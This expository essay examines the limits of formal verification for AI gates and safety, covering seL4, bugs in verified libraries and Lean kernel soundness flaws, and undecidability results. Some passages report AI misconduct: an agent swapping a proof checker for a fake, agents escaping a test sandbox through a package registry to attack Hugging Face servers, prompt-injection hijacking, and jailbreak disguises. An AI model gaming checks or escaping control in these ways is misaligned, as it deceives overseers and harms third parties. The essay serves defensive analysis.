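| Participants are honest | whether both ends recorded the same session | whether a user with a valid key intends harm |
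| Devices never reuse a key and packet number | whether a pair repeats | whether the model omits some other important step |
| Timing reveals nothing | whether each switch takes its fixed time | whether some unknown processor state affects timing |
| Nobody can find two files with one fingerprint | whether two files in hand collide | whether somebody has a fast method of finding collisions |
| Every action passes through the gate | whether each recorded effect has a matching gate entry | whether an unused route exists |
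| Operators respond | whether an answer arrives by a deadline | whether they will answer next time |
| Keys stay secret | whether a signature appears that the holder did not make | whether somebody holds an unused copy |
| Operators judge correctly | whether they reject harmful requests planted as tests | whether they will recognise a new kind of harm |

Ann and Ben could detect Lowe's attack by comparing records, because Ben's would show a session with Ann that is missing from hers. Neither would notice anything wrong from their own messages alone. They would need a way to compare records that Zed could not tamper with.

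Complete mediation also needs evidence from outside the gate, because an action that avoids the gate leaves no entry in its log. If the bank's statement lists 41 payments and the gate's log lists 40, one payment took another route. The operator learns this only after the money has gone, and can make the comparison only for effects that somebody else records. Even if the two lists agree, there may be another route that no agent has used yet.

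## What do the proofs assume about code, hardware and the proof checker?

The gate's count *n* is a whole number in the table, but a real computer stores it in a fixed number of bits. An 8-bit counter holds values up to 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0. If 256 actions are in progress, the counter reads 0, so the gate closes as soon as somebody presses stop, and all 256 actions can take effect while it is Closed. The safety theorem is still true of the model, because *n* never wraps round there.

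Several links connect a theorem to a running machine. The source code should follow the model, and a compiler turns that code into processor instructions. A runtime, the support code that works alongside the program, manages memory and files. The hardware has to carry out the instructions as its manual describes, and somebody has to trust the program that checked the proof. Faults have turned up in each of these links. Kang and Kim observe that a proof of safety removes some of the risk and moves the rest elsewhere.

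### seL4, link by link

An operating-system kernel controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. A designer could run the gate on the seL4 kernel and put the agent in a separate compartment that can reach the network only through the gate. Complete mediation would then depend on the kernel keeping the gate and the agent apart.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a refinement proof for the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof first shows that a detailed specification of the kernel's data structures and steps refines an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel should do. It then shows that the C code refines the detailed specification. As a result, the C code never writes past the end of a buffer and never loops forever during a call. The proof is about 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

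That proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, removed this assumption for a version of the kernel compiled with gcc, an ordinary compiler with no correctness proof. They checked gcc's output for this one program instead of verifying gcc itself. They used a formal model of the processor to work out what each compiled function does, then proved that it matches the C. This proof would have failed if gcc had mistranslated part of the kernel. The theorem now depends on the model of the processor's instructions instead of on the compiler.

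The developers publish a list of their remaining assumptions. For a gate running on seL4, they would matter in these ways:

| What the developers assume | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | a mistake when switching between programs gives the agent the gate's privileges |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state | the invariants are false from the beginning |
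| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | a program keeps access to memory that the kernel has taken away |
| Devices that write directly to memory are trustworthy or confined by hardware | a network card overwrites the gate's rules |
| The hardware works as specified and nobody tampers with it | a faulty memory chip flips the bit that records the mode |

The assumption that processors behave as modeled is the hardest to check. Spectre showed that they behaved differently from their models, as Coopersmith (2026) remarked on a security mailing list.

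Each proof also covers only particular configurations. By 2025, seL4 had proofs for C code on 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, 64-bit RISC-V and 64-bit x86 processors. The proofs about compiled code covered only 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, and the ordinary multicore version had no complete proof. An engineer who switches on a second core to make the gate faster would therefore be running a kernel that the theorem does not cover, even though it has the same name and most of the same code.

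Most proofs about AI gates cover fewer links than this. Dobrin and Chmiel's circuit breaker proof covers production source code but assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. McCann's theorems are about a model of Mashin, and random tests connect that model to the running system.

### What testers found in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. One was IronFleet, whose running code has machine-checked proofs of safety and liveness. The others were Chapar, a data store, and an implementation of the Raft protocol built with the Verdi framework.

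"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some could crash a server or give clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the shim, the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

Several of the shim bugs violated assumptions that a proof had made about its surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed reliable message delivery, but on a real network a duplicated message could make the stored data inconsistent, and a lost one could stall the system. A liveness theorem that assumes messages arrive therefore depends on the short piece of code that resends lost ones. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for these interfaces that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so most of them would have taken fairly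 little effort to find.

Unlike that study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) had a comparison group, giving verified and unverified compilers the same tests. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the outputs differed. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

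One of the compilers Csmith tested was CompCert, most of which has a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. Csmith found some faults in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Others arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Csmith found no bugs in the optimising stages, where other compilers had many. After about six years of processor time, a 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested for which Csmith found no wrong code.

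*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post by Kiran Gopinathan, describes a more recent test, in which he tried to break lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back.

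Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that the AI agent testing it, a version of Claude, would not give up because the code was verified. The agent then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs. They ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

They did find two faults outside it. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems, and it used a size written in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program tried to create an extremely large array, the calculation of its size could wrap round to a small number, like the gate's 8-bit counter. The program could then write far past the end of the memory allocated to it. Every version of Lean up to that point had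 this fault, so it could affect programs unrelated to lean-zip.

A run of 105 million tests without a memory error is strong but limited evidence. If the inputs were independent random samples, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million such inputs trigger one. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and these fuzzers checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a file that decompressed to the wrong contents. The theorem covers that kind of error, but only for files that lean-zip itself compressed, and a hostile file may not be one of them.

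All three investigations suggest that verification works where people apply it. Csmith provides the best evidence, because the same random programs exposed optimiser bugs in the other compilers but none in CompCert. The other two give weaker evidence, because developers tend to verify the parts they understand best, which might have had fewer bugs anyway. But an operator has to run the whole system, including the unverified parts. Anyone who can crash the gate's archive reader can halt the gate, even if its central rules have a proof.

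### Flaws in verified cryptographic libraries

Gates usually rely on a cryptographic library to check signatures on approvals and stop commands. A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be for users to tell which parts of such a library have proofs.

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, which it describes as a formally verified cryptography library, and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of these nine was a mismatch in byte order between versions for different processors, which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's protection against future quantum computers. Another was a counter that could wrap round, causing the library to reuse a number with the same key. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi exploited the same kind of reuse.

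*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, quoted Cryspen's claim that its verified code was bug-free and reported three bugs, two in specifications and one in a proof. The firm's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) added a fourth a week later. To run fast, libcrux uses special processor instructions that work on many numbers at once. Its proofs have to rely on axioms (statements accepted without proof) about how these instructions behave, and some of the axioms were false. The proofs that used them were therefore unsound, even though the proof checker worked correctly.

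Before either post appeared, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had replied to the firm's first findings, dated 5 February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He explained that Cryspen had not verified all of libcrux and that it trusted the compiler's built-in functions for special instructions. He said Cryspen had always described its assumptions clearly to clients but was now revising its documentation to state the guarantees more precisely.

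Cryspen also changed how it warns users. Under a policy included in *libcrux 0.0.4* and in force since February 2026, it issues a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs, reasoning that any bug in a cryptographic library may be a vulnerability. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that strongly sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan admitting to a reporter that "we did not do great with these advisories."

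The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Nine of the 13 flaws were outside the verified code, as one would expect from Bhargavan's explanation, and the other four were in what the proofs stated, assumed or argued. Kobeissi's stronger point is that a customer who reads "formally verified" on the front page and never sees the list of exclusions will rely on proofs that do not exist.

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines how Cryspen translates its code for verification. Cryspen's developers write in Rust, but they prove theorems about a translation into F*, a language designed for proofs. A tool called hax does the translation in 35 phases. Kobeissi identifies three kinds of gap between the original and the translation, one of which arises when a phase distorts something that matters for security. A theorem proved about the F* version may then not hold for the Rust program that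 users run. In seL4, the later proof about compiled code helps to close gaps of this kind because it compares the C that the developers verified with the instructions that the processor receives.

### When the proof checker is wrong

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are large programs, but their designers try to ensure that only a small part has to be correct. In Lean, a person, an automatic tool or an AI model can produce a proof by any method. A component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) then checks every step of the finished proof. A mistake elsewhere in Lean should only cause a proof to fail. The kernel's check matters more as proofs get longer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines of Lean, far more than anybody will read.

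A bug in the kernel is more serious because it may allow Lean to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so someone with such a proof could also "prove" that a gate with no rules is safe. Lean's developers call these faults soundness bugs, because a sound system cannot prove false statements.

Lean's release notes for the month from 22 July to 21 August 2026 list eight definite soundness bugs. People using AI models found at least five of them:

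| Fixed | Who found it | Effect on independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, through an AI-assisted "disproof" | comparator accepted the false proof, as did an outdated version of nanoda |
| 21 August (stored comparisons) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejected both of the false proofs built on it |
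| 21 August (recognising propositions) | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August (memory management) | Selsam, with internal models | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were not affected |

Lean's developers recommend the tool Comparator for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. It can use the official kernel, but keeps that kernel apart from any code the proof's author wrote. Nanoda is a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, so it should not share the official kernel's programming mistakes.

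The first bug was the least worrying. According to Lean's notes of 22 July 2026, an attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator is designed to prevent such attacks.

The second bug was more serious because it got past comparator. On 25 July, Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Three days later, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers produced a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. De Moura's team stressed that this was a programming mistake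 and not a flaw in the logic Lean implements.

The postmortem also reports that a version of nanoda that was only a week old accepted the false disproof. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept that part. The bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean's notes of 28 July 2026 advised anyone checking proofs from people they did not trust to update both programs.

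More faults then came to light as strong AI models examined Lean. Lean's notes of 10 August 2026 list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. Two of the five affected people who relied on comparator without an outside kernel. Lean's notes of 21 August 2026 describe the three that Selsam reported, along with a fault in GMP, a widely used library for large-number arithmetic. The portable Linux version of Lean had included an old release of GMP, whose errors could cause wrong results in the kernel. Selsam's memory-management bug was another 32-bit counter that could wrap round.

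These bugs probably did not invalidate any proofs written in good faith. According to Lean's notes of 14 September 2026, Selsam's three bugs all need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for developers checking their own work. A designer proving something about a gate is therefore unlikely to trigger one by accident.

That is less reassuring when an AI agent writes the proof. One agent that Cheng and colleagues tested swapped the proof checker for a fake. An agent under similar pressure to deliver a proof might look for a kernel bug, and AI models have now found and exploited such bugs. A company that asks an AI system to prove its own gate safe should treat that system as a possible attacker.

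Some proofs depend on more than the kernel. Lean's native_decide command settles a question by compiling and running a program, which is much faster than having the kernel work through every step. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case in which the compiled program and Lean's mathematical definition gave different answers about the same text. The security firm found the fault with the help of GPT-5.6 and used the contradiction to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug. Lean lists the use of native_decide as an extra axiom, so a careful reader could see that this proof also relied on the compiler.

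Rocq has also had bugs. In 2026, Tristan Stérin reported seven that an AI model had helped to find. CompCert's proof and McCann's 454 theorems about Mashin both rely on Rocq.

Dafny, which Moon and Varshney used for their agent framework, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. It has no small kernel like Lean's, so its users have to trust both the translator and the solver, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

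### Several checkers

The obvious remedy is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people. According to Lean's presentation of June 2026, disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. If two kernels each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one bad proof in a million.

This calculation suits accidental errors better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker can study both kernels in advance and needs only one proof that gets past both. Kumar's false disproof relied on two separate bugs, which are harder to find than one. De Moura's postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, since both programs had to fail and up-to-date versions would have caught the proof. That is true, but users could not have updated the official kernel before somebody discovered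 its bug, and on 25 July nobody had reported it.

Different kernels may also share a bug. One of Selsam's bugs was in both nanoda and the official kernel, so the false proof that used it needed no second bug to pass both. Lean4lean, another checker, had the bug behind the false Collatz disproof because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. But the developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug that made nanoda accept a false proof in August, which is a good reason to use more than two checkers.

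Lean's Kernel Arena compares the available checkers on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026, it had 36 entries, written in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL. The arena gave each of them 97 invalid proofs:

- 15 entries rejected all 97.
- 12 accepted none but failed to give an answer on at least one, because they crashed, ran out of time or did not support some feature.
- 9 accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst of them accepted six.

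The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean were all among the 15. Lean4lean also rejected 7 of the 150 valid proofs, which is inconvenient but does not threaten soundness. Some of the 36 entries are the same program compiled in different ways, so their results are not all independent. The tests contain only tricks that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect score in November would not have ruled out a bug that nobody had noticed.

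A more ambitious remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents the lean4lean checker as a step towards this. The checker is written in Lean, so its users can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. The correctness proof is still in progress. Even when complete, it could show that the checker follows the rules of Lean's logic, but not that those rules are consistent, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The checker would also still depend on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Gopinathan, Selsam and Trail of Bits all found faults.

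Running a second checker takes little time by comparison. In the arena, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which is far larger than any proof about a gate. Nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest entry took just over one.

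## Does a proof against known failures protect against unknown ones?

Suppose the gate's designer lists ten ways an agent might make an action take effect while the gate is Closed, and proves that each of them fails. Those ten proofs don't cover an eleventh way. A proof that no action can take effect while the gate is Closed covers every way the model can represent, including ways nobody has thought of. Designers may describe either result as verification against known failure modes, so a buyer has to ask which one they proved.

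### Listed attacks and unreachable outcomes

Change one row of the gate's table, so that the gate can close at any time while it is Stopping, even with actions still in progress. A designer might do this so that an action that hangs can no longer keep the gate from closing. Suppose that all ten attacks on the designer's list involve sending something late, such as a new action after the stop, a repeat of an old one, or a thousand requests at once. The designer can prove that every one of them fails, because the gate still admits actions only while it is Open. But the altered table allows this trace:

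Admit, Stop, Close, Finish.

The agent starts an action before the stop, and the action takes effect after the gate has closed, even though the agent sends nothing late and all ten theorems are still true.

Now suppose the designer tries to prove that the outcome itself is unreachable, using the earlier invariant "if the mode is Closed, then *n* = 0". The designer has to check five rows. The Close row fails because it can now lead to Closed with *n* = 1, so the designer finds the fault without having imagined the attack.

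Write *B* for the bad outcome and *F*₁ to *F*₁₀ for the listed attacks. Proving that none of the ten succeeds excludes *B* only if the designer can also prove that

*B* ⇒ *F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*₁₀,

which means that the list is complete. People can seldom prove this about attacks, because an attack can be a sequence of any length. An invariant proof also works through a list, but it is a list of the kinds of step the model allows, and the gate's table has exactly five.

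Kang and Kim explain the difference by the logical form of the claim. "This program is safe" means that for every input and every number of steps, the program causes no violation. Logicians call this a Π₁ ("pi-one") statement. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of passed tests proves it, so a defender needs an argument that covers every case. "This program has an exploit" is a Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement, which an attacker can prove with one working exploit.

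Kang and Kim prove that a company cannot, in general, close this gap by having a very capable AI system attack its product before release. Any automated attacker that makes a limited number of attempts on each program and then reports either an exploit or "none found" will report "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its attempts are. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would produce a method that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no such method exists. Testing of this kind is still worth doing, because a better attacker finds more flaws for the same money, but a report of "none found" does not prove that a program is safe.

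Strictly, Turing's result applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so in principle somebody could check them all. But 300 bits already allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits. Kang and Kim conclude that the difference between finite and infinite memory hardly matters to a defender.

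### New causes, missing causes and unnamed harms

A failure can be unknown in three ways, and a proof that an outcome is unreachable helps with only one of them.

An invariant covers a new cause of failure if the model contains every step involved, because it holds for those steps in any order. One example is the action that finishes after the gate has closed. The designer had not thought of that order, but all its steps are in the model.

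**Causes outside the model.** KRACK and Spectre worked because the models left out a step or a signal that attackers could use. The July 2026 breach is a case involving AI agents, which OpenAI was running on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents could get software through a package registry, the only component with limited internet access. They escaped through it by chaining several unknown vulnerabilities. About 700 agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and collected login credentials. The tests had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but an attacker could also make it send requests to other servers.

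The gate's specification limits what happens after a stop, but not the combined effect of permitted actions while the gate is Open. An agent could make a thousand permitted payments that together bankrupt the company, or send permitted emails persuading the operator never to press stop, and the gate would still meet its specification. A designer who thinks of such a harm can add a rule against it, but cannot prove that the rules cover every harm, because there is no mathematical definition of harm to check them against.

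Harm to other people's systems is especially hard to specify. A program might be provably immune to attack and still send ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe that database, including the bug.

### Can a proof of correctness stop attacks nobody listed?

Proofs of ordinary correctness can exclude more attacks than people expect. There are many known ways to make a system run an attacker's code. In a buffer overflow, the attacker sends more data than the program has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. In an SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. In return-oriented programming, the attacker chains together fragments of the program's existing code instead of injecting new code. New variants keep appearing, so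 a designer who tries to prove each one impossible will always be behind.

A short argument avoids the list:

1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that the attacker's code could carry out.
2. Suppose there were some way to make the system run code of the attacker's choice.
3. The attacker could then choose code that does the forbidden thing.
4. Some run of the system would therefore violate the specification, which contradicts the proof that no run does.

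For an internet service that adds positive numbers, proving even a specification as weak as "every answer is positive" rules out code injection, because injected code could answer 0. It doesn't matter whether any attacker would want that answer. Similar reasoning applies to an attacker who can freely alter the system's stored data or sensor readings. Either that information doesn't affect whether the system meets the specification, or the attacker can use it to cause a violation.

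The argument depends on step 4, because the attacker's entry point must exist in the model that the proof covers. For the gate, this depends on how detailed the model is:

- **A proof about the table** excludes no code injection at all. The table has no memory, so nothing in it can overflow. A gate with a buffer overflow and one without can share the same table and the same theorem.
- **A proof about source code** excludes faults in that code but can miss an entry point below it, such as the memory fault in the Lean runtime beneath lean-zip.
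- **A proof about processor instructions**, like the one for seL4, includes memory as the processor uses it, so a buffer overflow would make the proof fail. An attacker would have to enter through something still outside the model, such as faulty hardware.

The proof excludes an entry point only if an attacker could also use it to break the specification. If the specification says only that "every answer is positive", an attacker could still make the service answer 5 when asked for 2 + 2. A full specification, which requires the correct sum, would exclude this attack, but neither specification excludes an attacker who learns a secret from the timing of the answers without changing them.

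This limits how far the argument applies to AI agents. Hidden text on a web page can take over a language model much as injected code takes over a program. A hijacked agent still cannot break the gate's rules, so the proved properties hold whether or not the agent has been hijacked. The proof therefore doesn't rule out hijacking, which matters a great deal to the agent's owner. To apply the argument to the agent itself, a designer would have to prove that the agent meets a specification of its behavior, and there is no known way to do that for a large language model.

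### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

How much of the world a model can include was the subject of a public dispute in 2024. The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. Their examples included DNA synthesis machines and drones with proofs of safe behaviour. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, answered that nobody should expect strong guarantees of this kind in the near term, for five reasons:

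- **Proofs are about symbols.** Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.
- **The most serious threats are too complex to model.** To predict exactly what a new virus would do, one would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
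- **The starting data are missing.** Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain.
- **AI will help too late.** It may speed up the proofs, but Dickson expected major help with the whole problem to come only with superintelligence, if at all.
- **A proof does not identify a machine.** Somebody still has to inspect the device in the room to establish that it is the one the proof describes.

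Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but rejected his conclusion. His proposal for DNA was much simpler than predicting the effects of a virus. A synthesis machine could reject any sequence without a digital signature from an approving body, and could erase its own keys if anyone tampered with it. Another reader similarly objected that researchers had proposed a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is easier than the proposal Dickson attacked.

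That objection to the point about simulating human bodies is fair, but the simpler proposals protect less against unknown dangers. A machine that blocks a list of pathogens will still make a dangerous one that is not on the list. If the machine instead requires a signature, the judgement falls to the people who sign, and they may approve a sequence whose danger nobody has recognised.

Omohundro also noted that engineers already build reliable bridges by following tested rules. A proof assistant could encode those rules, and anyone could then check that a design follows them. A critic replied that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. An AI system designing a bridge to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proving designs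 safe against every action available to a defined class of adversaries. Someone still has to define that class, so the proof again depends on what the model includes.

They then discussed a 2024 accident in which a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro thought that better safety engineering could have prevented such a disaster. A critic asked what model one could use to prove that a ship will not lose power. In a circuit diagram the power supply never fails, so the proof would be trivial, while a proof from basic physics would be impossible. Omohundro conceded that one cannot prevent physical failures in general, and said the aim was to limit their probability and the damage they cause.

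This concession brings the two sides closer than their titles suggest. Dickson had already written that claims about rough failure rates "would be much more reasonable". In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds. He also describes a small success in which researchers extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and proved in Dafny that it works for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favouring formal verification but finding that many papers claim too much for it.

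Events since 2024 support Omohundro's view of the power of AI provers. He had reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many with proofs in Lean. His warnings about AI attackers also look well founded after the July breach. But Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, and had argued that the main difficulty was in models and specifications. The July breach supports him, because the environment's testers had misunderstood what one of its components could do. The verified mechanisms of 2026 are also narrow, such as gates and permission systems. They are closer to what Omohundro recommended than to what Dickson criticised, and none of their proofs covers what a permitted action will do to the world.

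### Theorems about judging every program

Several recent papers go further than Dickson and argue that complete verification of AI is mathematically impossible. Most of them build on results from the 1930s to the 1950s, including Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on the answers a program gives and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

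The proof works like David and colleagues' argument that no general method can certify every new tool. It builds a new program that first runs an arbitrary program *X* and, only if *X* finishes, behaves like a program that has the property. If a program that never answers already has the property, the new program instead behaves like one that lacks it once *X* finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such programs have the property could also tell whether any *X* finishes.

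*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to AI systems that can run any program. Its main conclusion is that no algorithm can certify the safety of all such systems while always being right, giving an answer and running fast. Limiting the systems to finite hardware helps only partly. The paper concedes that one can in principle check a single fixed, finite system exhaustively, although this may take far too long. But by a theorem of Trakhtenbrot from 1950, no algorithm can decide, for every requirement written in first-order logic, whether all finite systems meet it.

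Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that modify themselves. The theorem assumes a rule for self-modification that depends only on how the current version behaves and makes at least one safe system unsafe. By Rice's theorem again, no algorithm can then decide, for every system, whether the next modification will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

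That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which rules out a method that works for all systems but not a proof about a particular one. Suppose a system counts as safe if it answers every question, and it modifies itself by this rule: if the current version gives the same answer to questions 0 and 1, the next version adds 1 to every answer; otherwise, the next version never answers anything. The rule meets the theorem's conditions because it would make unsafe a system that answers each question with the question's own number. But if the first version answers 0 to every question, the next always answers 1, the one after that always answers 2, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version answers every question.

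Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI has written and decides from the code alone whether it may run. The theorem has three premises. The programs may be in any general-purpose language and have no time limit, the rules concern only what a program visibly does, and the rulebook must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle then asks what such evidence can confirm:

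| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

This kind of evidence can establish only claims that a finite record of events could prove. It can therefore confirm a violation of the first rule, which is a safety property, but nothing else in the table.

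For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would certify an unsafe program, so none exists. The search therefore never ends, and the program never does anything forbidden. This program is longer than the rulebook's checker by only a fixed amount.

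A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program than running it to the limit. A program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrived before the limit would be wrong.

Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed all the known unsafe ones. The problem comes from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, so this result offers little reassurance when the programs are written by an AI system that is trying to get past it.

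### Fixed guardrails and prompts that cannot be compressed

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every hostile prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), assumes that prompts can have any length, that the policy blocks infinitely many of them, and that a checker accepts only valid proofs of true statements about the blocked prompts. The theorem is that some true statement about a blocked prompt has no proof that the checker will accept.

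Vassilev uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", meaning that *x* cannot be compressed into *n* bits or fewer. Finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of all but finitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of it for some blocked prompt. A program could then search all blocked prompts and possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which it found an accepted proof. That program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for the search, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

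This is a valid argument about compression, but it doesn't show how an unprovable statement would let a harmful prompt through. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and no checker can prove that a very long blocked prompt is incompressible. But a few lines of code can find the word every time, so no prompt evades the policy.

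This filter would not stop someone who asked for the same instructions in other words. Real policies concern meaning, and Vassilev describes many ways to disguise it, including role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation, and words drawn with keyboard characters. NIST advises companies to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly. The record of successful attacks strongly supports that advice, much more than the theorem does.

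*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies the same method to records of what an AI did. Each record contains an input, the AI's output and the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many record lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all possible records comply with the policy, which guarantees that some compliant records are very complex. The theorem also assumes a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For large enough *n*, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form "this record complies and its complexity is above *n*".

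Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. That does not follow, because a verifier may be able to prove that a record complies and fail only to prove that its complexity is above the threshold. Suppose the policy forbids payments above £100, and every payment carries a random reference a million digits long. A verifier can read the amount and prove that the payment complies. It cannot prove that the reference is incompressible, but enforcing the policy does not require that proof.

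Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output. This is a sensible design, similar to a gate that checks each action as it arrives. But the program that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier, so if Hasan's conclusion were right, it would apply to this design too.

### One program built to be provable

Omohundro replied to arguments from undecidability that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because designers can build systems whose safety they can prove. Kang and Kim give the logical reason this works. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program is safe. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs.

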